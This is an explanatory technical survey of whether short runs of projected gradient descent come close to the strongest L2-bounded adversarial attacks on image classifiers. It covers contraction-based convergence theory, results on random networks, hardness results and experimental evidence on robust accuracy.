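# Whether a Few Steps of Projected Gradient Descent Are Near-Optimal for L2-Bounded Adversarial Attacks, and What Follows for Other Attacks

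## The L2 attack problem and how projected gradient descent works

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reprint the best-known case, in which faint noise makes an image classifier label a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Most research on such attacks sets a limit on the size of the alteration, then searches within it for the alteration that does the most harm.

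Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for an adversarial change to an image. Since 2017, many researchers have treated a short run of PGD as nearly the strongest attack possible under the same limit on the size of the change. Much of the evidence for that belief comes from attacks that cap the change to each pixel value, whereas L2 attacks cap the Euclidean length of the whole change.

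### The attacker's problem and the trainer's

Write x for the input, a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1, y for its correct label, and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. A loss L(x + δ, y) measures how badly the model does. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The attacker's problem is then

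maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d,

where ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) is the Euclidean or L2 length. The perturbations of length at most ε form the L2 ball, and ε is the attacker's budget. The L-infinity ball instead limits the largest change to any one coordinate.

The L2 and L-infinity balls have very different shapes, so a finding about one is only weak evidence about the other. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the customary L2 budget for it is 0.5. An attacker who spreads that budget evenly can change each value by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps, but can also concentrate it on a handful of pixels. The customary L-infinity budget of 8/255 limits each value to a change of eight steps but lets all of them change that much at once.

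A neural network's loss has many local peaks as a function of δ. As Mucsányi and colleagues point out, a gradient search is not guaranteed to find the highest one, even inside a very small ball. The loss it reaches is a lower bound on the true maximum.

Defenders care about this maximum because they train against it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula. With θ for the model's weights, and with their general set of allowed perturbations specialised to the L2 ball, it reads

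minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The bracket is the inner maximisation, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which repeatedly perturbs a batch of examples with an attack and updates the weights on the perturbed batch. The order of the minimisation and maximisation matters, and *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, stresses that the attacker moves second and knows the weights.

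Danskin's theorem justifies the procedure. It lets one find how the inner maximum changes with θ by taking a δ that attains the maximum and differentiating the loss there with δ held fixed. But the theorem requires a true maximiser, and PGD supplies an approximate one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows how training can fail as a result, using a toy model with one weight θ and the loss max(θx′, 0)², where the attacker may place x′ anywhere from −1 to 1. At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, and training on it would correctly shrink θ. But the loss is flat at x′ = 0, so an attack that starts there never moves. The gradient with respect to θ is also zero there, so training stops. A random start would help only half the time, because the loss is flat for every negative x′ too.

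Real networks rarely behave this badly. According to the tutorial, adversarial training works better the more closely one solves the inner problem. Liang and colleagues observe that in practice people usually stop the search after a few steps, which is sensible if those steps find a nearly optimal attack.

### One step in the L2 ball

PGD repeats two operations, a step uphill and a return to the ball. (The word "descent" is a leftover from minimisation; an attacker climbs.) From the current δ, the attacker computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ and then sets

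δ′ = δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂,

δ_new = min(1, ε / ‖δ′‖₂) · δ′.

The first line moves a distance α along the normalised gradient, which *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) describes as the standard step for L2 attacks. The second line is the projection, as given in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023). If δ′ is still inside the ball, the factor is 1 and δ′ is unchanged. Otherwise, the factor shrinks δ′ to length ε without changing its direction.

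Here is one update in two dimensions, ignoring the pixel range, with ε = 1 and α = 0.5. The current perturbation is δ = (0.35, 0.70), and the gradient there is g = (4, 3), which has length 5. The normalised gradient is (0.8, 0.6), so the step is (0.40, 0.30) and δ′ = (0.75, 1.00). The length of δ′ is 1.25, which exceeds ε, so we multiply it by 1/1.25 = 0.8 to get the new perturbation, (0.60, 0.80), which has length 1.

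In the L-infinity ball, the attacker instead steps along the sign of the gradient and projects by clamping each coordinate. With the same numbers, the sign vector is (1, 1), the step is (0.5, 0.5), and clamping (0.85, 1.20) gives (0.85, 1.00). The sign step would be the same for a gradient of (4, 0.03), whereas the L2 step would go almost entirely along the first axis. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) explain both rules in *Prior Convictions*. Each rule gives the step of unit size in its own norm that has the largest inner product with the gradient, and so raises the loss fastest locally.

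Mucsányi and colleagues use the sign step for balls of every norm and remark that the choice matters little in high dimensions. For L2, this is roughly true only for some gradients. If the entries of g follow a bell curve, a sign step gains about 80% as much as a normalised gradient step of the same Euclidean length, but it gains far less if a few entries dominate.

Each coordinate of x + δ is a pixel value that must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker clips it. In the L-infinity ball, clipping and projecting in either order gives the exact nearest allowed point. For the L2 ball, Liang and colleagues prove that clipping and rescaling always produce an allowed perturbation, but in general not the nearest one, which introduces a small error. In their experience, clipping before rescaling comes closer.

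The attacker has three more choices to make: where to start, how far to step, and how often to try again.

A run can start at δ = 0 or at a random point in the ball. Random starts can help in training because, according to the tutorial, if the attack always starts from the same point, the network may learn a loss surface that is shallow there and steep nearby.

The step size α limits how far the perturbation can move in a given number of steps. Crossing the ball from one side to the other takes at least 2ε/α steps, and with α = ε/4, three steps from the centre cannot reach the surface. If α is too large, the perturbation jumps around without settling. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems. They also found that the loss levels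 off after a few iterations at most step sizes, so the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. To address this, they propose Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls.

A restart runs the attack again from another random point, and the attacker keeps the best result for each input. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which concerns the L-infinity ball, evaluates attacks carefully. It tunes the step size separately for each ε, using five restarts of 40 steps, and checks for success at every step instead of only the last. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several restarts per batch during training, since each example gets a new random start the next time it is used.

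### Three things "near-optimal" can mean

An attack can be near-optimal in loss, in robust accuracy or in length, and the example above is enough to distinguish them. Suppose the gradient is (4, 3) everywhere, so that a perturbation adds 4δ₁ + 3δ₂ to the loss. The most that any perturbation in the ball can add is 5, at (0.8, 0.6). The single update raised the added loss from 3.5 to 4.8, which is 96% of the maximum and near-optimal in loss by most standards.

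Now suppose the model makes an error once the added loss passes 4.9. An adversarial example exists, but the attack has missed it, so an evaluator who trusts the attack will count this input as safe. If the threshold were 2 instead, even a poor attack that reached only 2.5, half the maximum, would find an adversarial example.

Robust accuracy adds up those verdicts. Its true value is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. An attack can only overstate this value, by the share of inputs where an adversarial example exists but the attack did not find it. A shortfall in loss therefore doesn't affect the estimate on inputs that are easy or impossible to break, but it inflates the estimate greatly if many inputs are near the threshold.

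A second reason loss and accuracy can diverge is that cross-entropy is only a surrogate for error. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and one perturbation lowers the correct class to a probability of 0.20 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, at about 0.09 each. The cross-entropy is 1.61, but the answer is still correct. Another perturbation leaves the correct class at 0.45 and raises one rival to 0.50. The cross-entropy is only 0.80, but the model is wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly would choose the first perturbation, which leaves the answer correct. Croce and Hein discuss a surrogate that avoids this problem, the largest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, which is positive exactly when the model errs.

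Length belongs to a different optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ over δ, subject to the model misclassifying x + δ and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

*AttackBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, calls methods for this problem minimum-norm attacks and methods like PGD fixed-budget attacks. If the error comes at an added loss of 2, a perturbation of length just over 0.4 is enough, but PGD returned one of length 1. This isn't a defect, because PGD's objective doesn't reward short perturbations. Olivier and Raj note that strong fixed-budget attacks nearly always use their whole budget. A minimum-norm attack instead stops just past the decision boundary, with a perturbation close to the shortest and a loss well below the maximum. FAB, the method of *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), draws its random restarts at half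 the length of the best perturbation so far, so it searches a smaller region as it finds shorter perturbations.

Both kinds of attack can be used to measure robust accuracy. A minimum-norm attack needs only one set of runs to do this for every ε, by counting the inputs whose perturbation is no longer than ε, while PGD needs a new run for each budget. Cinà and colleagues base their "optimality" score on plots of robust accuracy against ε. They compare the area under each attack's curve with the area under a reference curve, which uses the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found for each input. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best result on every input, and 0 means that it found no adversarial perturbation in the range. The reference is strong because it pools over 100 implementations, but it could still miss smaller perturbations that none of them found.

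### How many steps count as a few

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is why people want to use few steps. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with T steps takes at least T + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 L-infinity steps of size 2 under a budget of 8, in units of brightness. Those steps are enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge, and nearly enough to cross it. For MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps. According to *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025), 10 steps are now standard in training, and evaluations typically use 20, 50 or 100, which takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as a plain prediction.

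Evaluators disagree about how many steps to run. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 L-infinity steps of size ε/4 with three restarts. Croce and Hein use 100 steps for each gradient-based run in AutoAttack, their standard set of four attacks, and test Auto-PGD with 25 to 1,000 steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), also on L-infinity, warns that a strong PGD evaluation may need a limit of thousands of steps. "A few" therefore means about 3 to 20 steps, the range that is practical for training, while a careful evaluation uses 100 to 1,000.

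The common belief about PGD is that, for a neural network and a fixed L2 budget ε, a single run of 3 to 20 steps from a random start, with a well-chosen step size, comes very close to the maximum loss on nearly every input. On this view, it comes so close that no other attack within the same L2 ball, however long it runs, would lower the measured robust accuracy by more than one or two percentage points.

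## Theory: when a few gradient steps are enough

A few gradient steps provably reach the worst perturbation in an L2 ball if the gradient changes little across the ball. The proof is short and gives an explicit threshold. It is much harder to determine whether trained networks meet that threshold, because most of the relevant theorems concern networks with random weights. We ignore the limits on pixel values until the end of the section because they complicate the analysis.

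### Linear and nearly linear losses

Suppose the loss is linear, so that L(x + δ) = L(x) + g · δ for a fixed gradient g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points along g. The best perturbation in the ball is therefore

δ = εg / ‖g‖₂,

which adds ε‖g‖₂ to the loss. An attacker who starts at δ = 0 and takes one step of length ε or more lands there exactly, and no other attack can do better.

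The formula also covers a two-class linear classifier, which *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) uses to compare norms. As the classifier's weights change, the L2 optimum moves continuously around a sphere, while the L-infinity optimum sits at a corner of a cube and jumps by 2ε along a coordinate whenever the corresponding weight changes sign. A small error in the gradient's direction therefore weakens an L2 attack only slightly, and the proof below relies on this.

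Now let the loss curve. Its gradient is β-Lipschitz if, for any two perturbations δ and δ′ in the ball, the gradients at x + δ and x + δ′ differ by at most β‖δ − δ′‖₂. Write g for the gradient at x itself. A standard consequence is that the linear approximation is never far off:

|L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ| ≤ β‖δ‖₂² / 2 ≤ βε² / 2.

The one-step perturbation εg/‖g‖₂ therefore adds at least ε‖g‖₂ − βε²/2 to the loss, while no perturbation in the ball adds more than ε‖g‖₂ + βε²/2. The loss after one step is thus within βε² of the maximum.

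Whether that shortfall is small depends on the ratio κ = βε/‖g‖₂, where βε is the most the gradient can change between the centre of the ball and its edge, and ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's length at the centre. One step achieves at least (2 − κ)/(2 + κ) of the largest possible gain, which is 90% at κ = 0.1 and 60% at κ = 0.5.

### A condition for reaching the global maximum

After the first step, the attacker can compute the gradient at the new point and use it to aim again from the centre of the ball:

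δ_new = ε∇L(x + δ) / ‖∇L(x + δ)‖₂.

This is PGD with a very long step, because the old δ then has almost no effect on where the projection lands.

Suppose that ‖g‖₂ > 2βε, or equivalently that κ is below 1/2. Inside the ball, the gradient differs from g by at most βε, so its length never falls below τ = ‖g‖₂ − βε, which is positive. For any vector v of length at least τ, the vector τv/‖v‖₂ is the projection of v onto a ball of radius τ, and projecting two points onto a ball never moves them further apart. Now apply the update to two perturbations δ and δ′. Their gradients differ by at most β‖δ − δ′‖₂, so the updated perturbations differ by at most

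(ε/τ) · β‖δ − δ′‖₂ = q‖δ − δ′‖₂, where q = βε / (‖g‖₂ − βε).

The condition makes q less than 1, so each update shrinks the distance between any two perturbations to at most q times its previous value. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the update leaves exactly one perturbation unchanged, and the iteration converges to it geometrically from any starting point.

That perturbation is the global maximum. The loss has a maximum in the ball, and it must lie on the surface because the gradient is never zero in the interior. At the maximum, the gradient must point straight outwards, since otherwise the attacker could increase the loss by moving along the surface. The update leaves such a point unchanged, and only one point has that property. For the same reason, the ball contains no other local maximum.

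The loss converges faster than the perturbation does, because moving a short distance r along the sphere away from the optimum costs only about r². Starting from δ = 0, the shortfall after k updates is at most

ε‖g‖₂ · (1 + 2κ)/2 · q^(2k).

At κ = 0.1, one update leaves a shortfall of less than 1% of ε‖g‖₂, whereas the simpler bound βε² gives 10%. At κ = 0.4, three updates bring the shortfall below 8% and ten bring it below 0.03%. So a few steps are enough when the condition holds with some margin.

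The result predates the literature on adversarial examples. Polyak (2001), in *Convexity of Nonlinear Image of a Small Ball with Applications to Optimization*, proved it for minimisation, with the same threshold and q. He derived it from the more general fact that a smooth map sends a small enough ball to a convex set. The ball is strongly convex, meaning its surface is curved everywhere, so a linear map sends it to a strongly convex set, and a slight nonlinearity doesn't destroy the convexity. Polyak notes that the theorem also holds for ellipsoids but not for norms whose balls have flat faces. The L-infinity ball is a cube, so this argument gives no guarantee for L-infinity attacks.

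The condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Convexity of a Small Ball Under Quadratic Map* (Dymarsky, 2014) calls Polyak's bound on the radius usually very conservative and derives a larger one for quadratic maps. *Gradient projection and conditional gradient methods for constrained nonconvex minimization* (Balashov, Polyak and Tremba, 2019) gives a test that an attacker could apply after the search instead of before it. In the notation used here, if PGD stops at a point on the surface where the gradient points straight outwards and is longer than βε, that point is the unique global maximum. The required gradient is only half as long as in the condition at the centre, but the attacker still needs to know β.

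Ordinary PGD stops at the same points but converges more slowly because its steps are shorter. A calculation near the optimum shows that a step of length α multiplies the error in δ by about (ε + αq)/(ε + α), not q. With κ = 0.1, q is 0.11, and the factor is 0.41 for α = 2ε, the initial step size of Auto-PGD, and 0.82 for α = ε/4. Ten steps with α = ε/4 still cut the shortfall in loss by about 98%.

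### Two worked examples

Suppose a perturbation δ with two coordinates changes the loss by 3δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₂², and let ε = 0.5. The gradient is (3, 1 + 2δ₂), so β = 2 and the gradient at the centre has length √10 ≈ 3.16. This exceeds 2βε = 2, so the theorem applies, with q = 0.46. Starting from δ = 0, the updates are as follows.

| Step | Gradient used | New δ | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (0.474, 0.158) | 1.606 |
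| 2 | (3, 1.316) | (0.458, 0.201) | 1.615 |
| 3 | (3, 1.402) | (0.453, 0.212) | 1.615 |

The maximum is also 1.615 to three decimals. A single step achieves more than 99% of it, and each further step reduces the error in δ to about a quarter of its previous value, faster than the theorem guarantees.

Now suppose the perturbation adds 0.1δ₂ + 2δ₂² to the loss, with ε = 1. The gradient is (0, 0.1 + 4δ₂), so β = 4. At the centre the gradient has length 0.1, below the threshold of 8, so the guarantee does not apply. The added loss has two local maxima, 2.1 at (0, 1) and 1.9 at (0, −1). An attacker who starts with δ₂ above −0.025 climbs to the first, and one who starts below that climbs to the second. If the model errs once the added loss exceeds 2, an attacker who starts below −0.025 misses the adversarial example at (0, 1), however many steps they take.

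The test at the end of the search gives the right result at both points here. At (0, 1) the gradient has length 4.1, which exceeds βε = 4 and proves that the maximum is global. At (0, −1) the length is only 3.9, so the point fails the test.

How often a random start leads to the worse maximum depends on the number of dimensions. If the attacker draws the start uniformly from the two-dimensional disc, this happens about 48% of the time. In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, as for a CIFAR-10 image, a random point has only a tiny component along any given axis. With the same loss, only about 8% of starts lead to the worse maximum, because the small slope of 0.1 usually outweighs the random offset. A search with a few restarts would almost certainly find the better one. Real losses may have more complicated shapes, but the calculation shows that a second local maximum doesn't necessarily make the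 attack much weaker.

### Quadratic losses

Both examples are cases of the trust-region subproblem, the name in optimisation for maximising or minimising a quadratic function over a Euclidean ball:

maximise g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ, subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Optimisers can solve this problem exactly even when it has several local maxima. If the solution lies on the surface, it satisfies

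(λI − H)δ = g and ‖δ‖₂ = ε,

for some number λ ≥ 0 at least as large as every eigenvalue of H. For a given λ, the equation on the left determines δ, except when λ equals an eigenvalue. That leaves one unknown number, which the solver finds by adjusting λ until δ has length ε. Dymarsky works through the equivalent minimisation on a sphere, including the awkward case in which g has no component along the steepest direction of curvature.

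In the second example, the size of λ distinguishes the two maxima. The largest eigenvalue of H is 4, and λ is 4.1 at (0, 1) but 3.9 at (0, −1), so only (0, 1) can be the solution. Without the term 0.1δ₂, the two maxima would tie, and an attack that started from the centre would stay there because the gradient would be zero.

Several local maxima do not by themselves make an attack problem hard. PGD can fail on a quadratic that a trust-region solver handles easily. But this solver works only if the loss is close to quadratic across the whole ball, which is another assumption about the network.

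### Convergence theorems for wide networks

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, analysed L2-bounded PGD on an actual neural network. Theirs has one hidden layer with softplus units, a smooth substitute for the common ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z). The loss is the squared error. They prove that, with high probability, PGD from a random start reaches the surface of the ball and comes close to a local maximum. The theorem needs the following conditions:

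- The weights are random, as they are before training.
- The number m of hidden units grows at least as fast as d^(5/2), where d is the number of input values.
- The budget ε is smaller than a quantity that shrinks like 1/(log m)².
- The step size η is below a similar limit and also below ε².
- The prediction error stays between two positive constants throughout the ball.

The proof first shows that the gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so PGD keeps making progress until it reaches the surface. Every point on the surface where PGD could stall is a local maximum or a local minimum, and a random start keeps the path away from the minima.

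This guarantee is much weaker than the common belief that a few steps are enough. For CIFAR-10, d^(5/2) is over 500 million hidden units, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The number of iterations grows like 1/η², so a step size of 0.01 implies about 10,000 iterations, again up to a constant factor. PGD then ends within a distance of order √η from the maximum. The main theorem also guarantees only a local maximum. For a still smaller ε, Deng and colleagues show that the surface has only one local maximum, which is therefore global. This agrees with the contraction argument, because shrinking the ball reduces κ.

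Their experiments suggest that PGD has more difficulty escaping bad starting points after long adversarial training. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST, rescaled the images to a small range and started PGD near points of lowest loss on the surface. PGD escaped easily before training and after a few epochs of adversarial training, but had much more difficulty after many epochs. This is a severe test, since an ordinary random start would rarely be so bad. Even so, the result is a reason not to extend a theorem about random weights to trained ones.

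### One step in a random network

Other theorems show that gradients lead to an adversarial example a short L2 distance away, without showing that they reach the maximum loss. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs, following the gradient changes the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖₂/√d, up to logarithmic factors. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, ‖x‖₂/√d is 0.5, which is the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Their proof covers a continuous path along the gradient or many very small steps, and requires only that the gradient's norm stay large enough along the way.

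Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) reduced the search to one step in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. They show that, with high probability, when the input is scaled to length √d, the output and its gradient both have size of order 1, and for smooth units the Hessian has size only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. A step of constant length is then enough to change the output's sign, and the gradient hardly changes direction over that distance. In the condition above, κ is of order 1/√d, so these networks satisfy it easily when d is large.

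For the same reasons, the single gradient step is close to the shortest possible attack. If the gradient changes by at most a fraction ρ of its length over the relevant distance, no perturbation shorter than |f|/((1 + ρ)‖∇f‖₂) can change the sign of the output f, and a gradient step of length at most |f|/((1 − ρ)‖∇f‖₂) is enough to change it. With ρ = 0.1, the step is at most about 22% longer than the shortest perturbation.

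Bubeck and colleagues also tested the prediction numerically, on 10,000 combinations of random networks and inputs for each network size. In networks with one hidden layer, more than 50 input dimensions and more than 50 hidden units, a gradient step changed the sign of the output every time. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks had to be larger.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved a one-step result for any fixed depth, provided the layers are wide enough. But their proof requires the minimum width to grow as a power of the logarithm of the largest width, with an exponent of 240 per hidden layer, so the result describes a limit rather than any network in use. They also show that extremely deep random networks compute nearly constant functions, which have no adversarial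 examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the one-step result for two-layer networks to a broader class of units.

None of these results covers trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues list as an open problem whether trained networks keep the near-linearity of random ones. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled each image to length 28, and for most of the 1,000 images they tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. This confirms that gradients remain useful after training, but it doesn't show that they lead to the best perturbation in a fixed ball.

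### What hardness results rule out

No efficient algorithm is likely to solve the attack problem for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Those constraints can describe an L-infinity ball. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the smallest adversarial perturbation in L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes) to within a factor of 0.99 ln n for every network of n neurons.

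Neither theorem is about the L2 ball, though there is little reason to expect worst-case L2 problems to be easy. The theorems don't conflict with the contraction proof. A hardness proof needs only some networks to be difficult, and it can use weights chosen to encode a logical puzzle. The contraction proof covers only networks whose gradients barely change within the ball, which excludes a network that encodes a hard puzzle in its many switches. The hardness results therefore rule out a universal guarantee for PGD but give no estimate of how often it fails on image classifiers.

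### Whether trained networks are linear enough

To test the condition on a trained network, one has to choose the right function. Cross-entropy adds curvature of its own, even for a linear classifier. Let z be the correct score minus the wrong score for such a classifier with two classes, let w be the gradient of z, and let p be the probability that it gives to the correct class. The cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−z)), and its gradient has length (1 − p)‖w‖₂. If the ball reaches the decision boundary, it contains points where p = 1/2 and the curvature is ‖w‖₂²/4. The condition ‖g‖₂ > 2βε then becomes

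ε‖w‖₂ < 2(1 − p),

while reaching the boundary requires ε‖w‖₂ ≥ ln(p/(1 − p)). Both can hold only if p is below about 0.66. Applied directly to cross-entropy, the theorem thus excludes every successful attack on a confident prediction, although a single step is exactly optimal for this classifier.

Applying the condition to −z instead of cross-entropy fixes this. With two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever z falls, so the two functions have the same maximiser. Their gradients also point the same way, so the normalised updates are identical. For a linear classifier, −z has no curvature, so the guarantee holds again. The same substitution is valid for a neural network with two classes. With more classes, the attacker can take one wrong class at a time and maximise its score minus the correct class's score. The MALT attack goes further by choosing its target classes on the assumption that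 networks are nearly linear at this scale.

Measurements on trained networks show that how close the loss is to linear depends heavily on the type of training. *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarial training sharply reduced the curvature of the loss around test images. It also found that training networks directly for low curvature made them more robust to L-infinity attacks. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) measured the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within an L-infinity ball. Networks trained against only one or two PGD steps could become strongly nonlinear, while training against more steps kept the gap much smaller.

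So a few steps are most likely to be nearly optimal against models that have already gone through multi-step adversarial training. This helps in evaluating good defences, but much less in evaluating unknown ones. Bubeck and colleagues point out that training against a one-step attack can produce a network that resists one step but not several. Such a network can't be nearly linear at the scale of the attack, because if it were, one step would have succeeded too.

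These measurements don't establish the contraction condition for L2 attacks. The usual L2 ball of radius 0.5 around a CIFAR-10 image extends beyond the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, even though the corners of the L-infinity ball are at a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from the image. Near-linearity throughout the L-infinity ball therefore guarantees near-linearity in an L2 ball around the image only up to a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. Curvature at a single point also gives only a lower bound on β, which must hold for the entire L2 ball. At best, the evidence makes near-optimality plausible for adversarially trained models.

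### ReLU units and pixel limits

A ReLU network does not satisfy the smoothness assumption for any finite β, because its gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off. Between jumps the scores are linear, so measuring their second derivatives at a point would give zero and not reveal the jumps.

Making the ball smaller doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the input sits on a switch and the perturbation adds 3δ₁ + max(δ₂, −0.9δ₂) to the loss. There is one local maximum in the direction (3, 1), which raises the loss by 3.162ε, and another in the direction (3, −0.9), which raises it by 3.132ε. Both exist for every ε above zero, so the proof that the maximum is unique fails however small the ball is. However, a search that finds the lower maximum still achieves about 99% of the largest possible increase.

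This suggests a weaker condition that ReLU networks can meet. Suppose the gradient everywhere in the ball is within a distance r of the gradient g at the centre. The linear approximation is then off by at most rε, and one step falls at most 2rε short of the maximum. The gradient can change abruptly as long as it stays within r of g. Bubeck and colleagues prove something similar for random ReLU networks by counting the units that switch on or off. For an input with d = 3,072 dimensions and length √d ≈ 55, their formula gives a probability of at most about 7% that a perturbation of length 1 switches any given unit. In a wide network, the effects of those switches mostly cancel out.

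Requiring every pixel to stay between 0 and 1 restricts the allowed set to a part of the ball with flat faces, so the set is no longer strongly convex. The contraction proof still works if no pixel reaches its limit during the search. But many photographs contain pure black or white areas, where pixels are already at a limit, and most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly 0.

When pixel values have a limited range, even a linear loss can require several steps. Take two pixels with values (1, 0.5), a gradient of (4, 3) and ε = 0.4. Without the pixel limits, the best perturbation is (0.32, 0.24). But the first pixel is already at its maximum, so clipping leaves (0, 0.24), which adds 0.72 to the loss. The best allowed perturbation is (0, 0.4), which adds 1.2. Recomputing the full step from the original image gives (0, 0.24) every time. Ordinary PGD adds each step to the current perturbation,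 so it keeps raising the second pixel. With steps of 0.1, it gets from (0, 0.24) to the optimum in three more steps if it clips before rescaling. If it rescales first, it settles at about (0, 0.394), just short of the optimum.

For a linear loss, the attacker can also compute the optimal perturbation directly. It changes each pixel i by t·gᵢ, clipped to the range −xᵢ to 1 − xᵢ, and the attacker increases t until the perturbation has length ε or every pixel with a nonzero gradient has reached its limit. This requires a search over t but no further gradients. For a curved loss, this solution could replace the step from the centre in the update above, but the contraction guarantee would no longer hold. A tiny change in the gradient can move the best point from one end of a flat face to the other, as in the L-infinity ball.

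## Experiments that run PGD many times from random starts

Theory doesn't settle whether trained networks are easy to attack, so the belief that PGD is near-optimal rests mainly on experiments. The most influential is a 2017 study in which Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points around the same image and found that the runs ended at about the same loss. All of these runs were in the L-infinity ball.

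### The 2017 landscape study

The first experiment tracked the loss over 20 runs on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Each run started at a uniformly random point in the ball. The loss rose steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps, and the curves stayed close together, especially on CIFAR-10.

The second experiment used far more runs on fewer images. For five images from each dataset, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points and continued each run until its loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image formed a narrow cluster with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the final losses were much lower for the latter.

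The runs reached separate peaks of similar height, so a shared peak doesn't explain why their final losses clustered so narrowly. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The angles are weak evidence on their own, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. The loss along the straight line between two end points is stronger evidence. It was highest at the two ends and dipped in the middle, but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

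This problem is easy for a different reason than the one in the contraction proof, where the loss is guaranteed to have a single peak. One gradient step also can't solve it. Some of the perturbations PGD found had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so they pointed partly away from the direction in which the loss first rose fastest.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these results that no attack using only gradients would find much better local maxima than PGD does. If so, a network trained to resist PGD should resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist, but argued that gradient-only attacks would have trouble finding them. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

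So the original conjecture was about what attackers can find. The belief that PGD comes close to the true maximum is a stronger claim. The difference matters little to a defender who expects only gradient-based attacks, but a great deal to anyone who wants to know the true robust accuracy.

### Steps and restarts in the accuracy tables

These results from the same paper show how much robust accuracy depends on the length of the attack. They are for adversarially trained networks under L-infinity attacks, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

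| Dataset | Steps | Runs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 1 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 1 | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, 7 steps were not enough by the standard of one or two percentage points, since going to 20 steps lowered accuracy by another 4.2 points. The network classified 87.3% of unperturbed images correctly, so 7 steps had fooled about nine-tenths of the images that 20 steps could fool. On an ordinary network, the extra steps lowered accuracy only from 4.1% to 3.5%, because 7 steps had already fooled it on nearly every image.

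On MNIST, a single 40-step run fooled 5.6% of the test set, while the heaviest attack fooled 9.5%. The single run therefore missed about four in ten of the images that the heaviest attack fooled. This is partly because 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel value by at most 0.4, but the ball is 0.6 wide.

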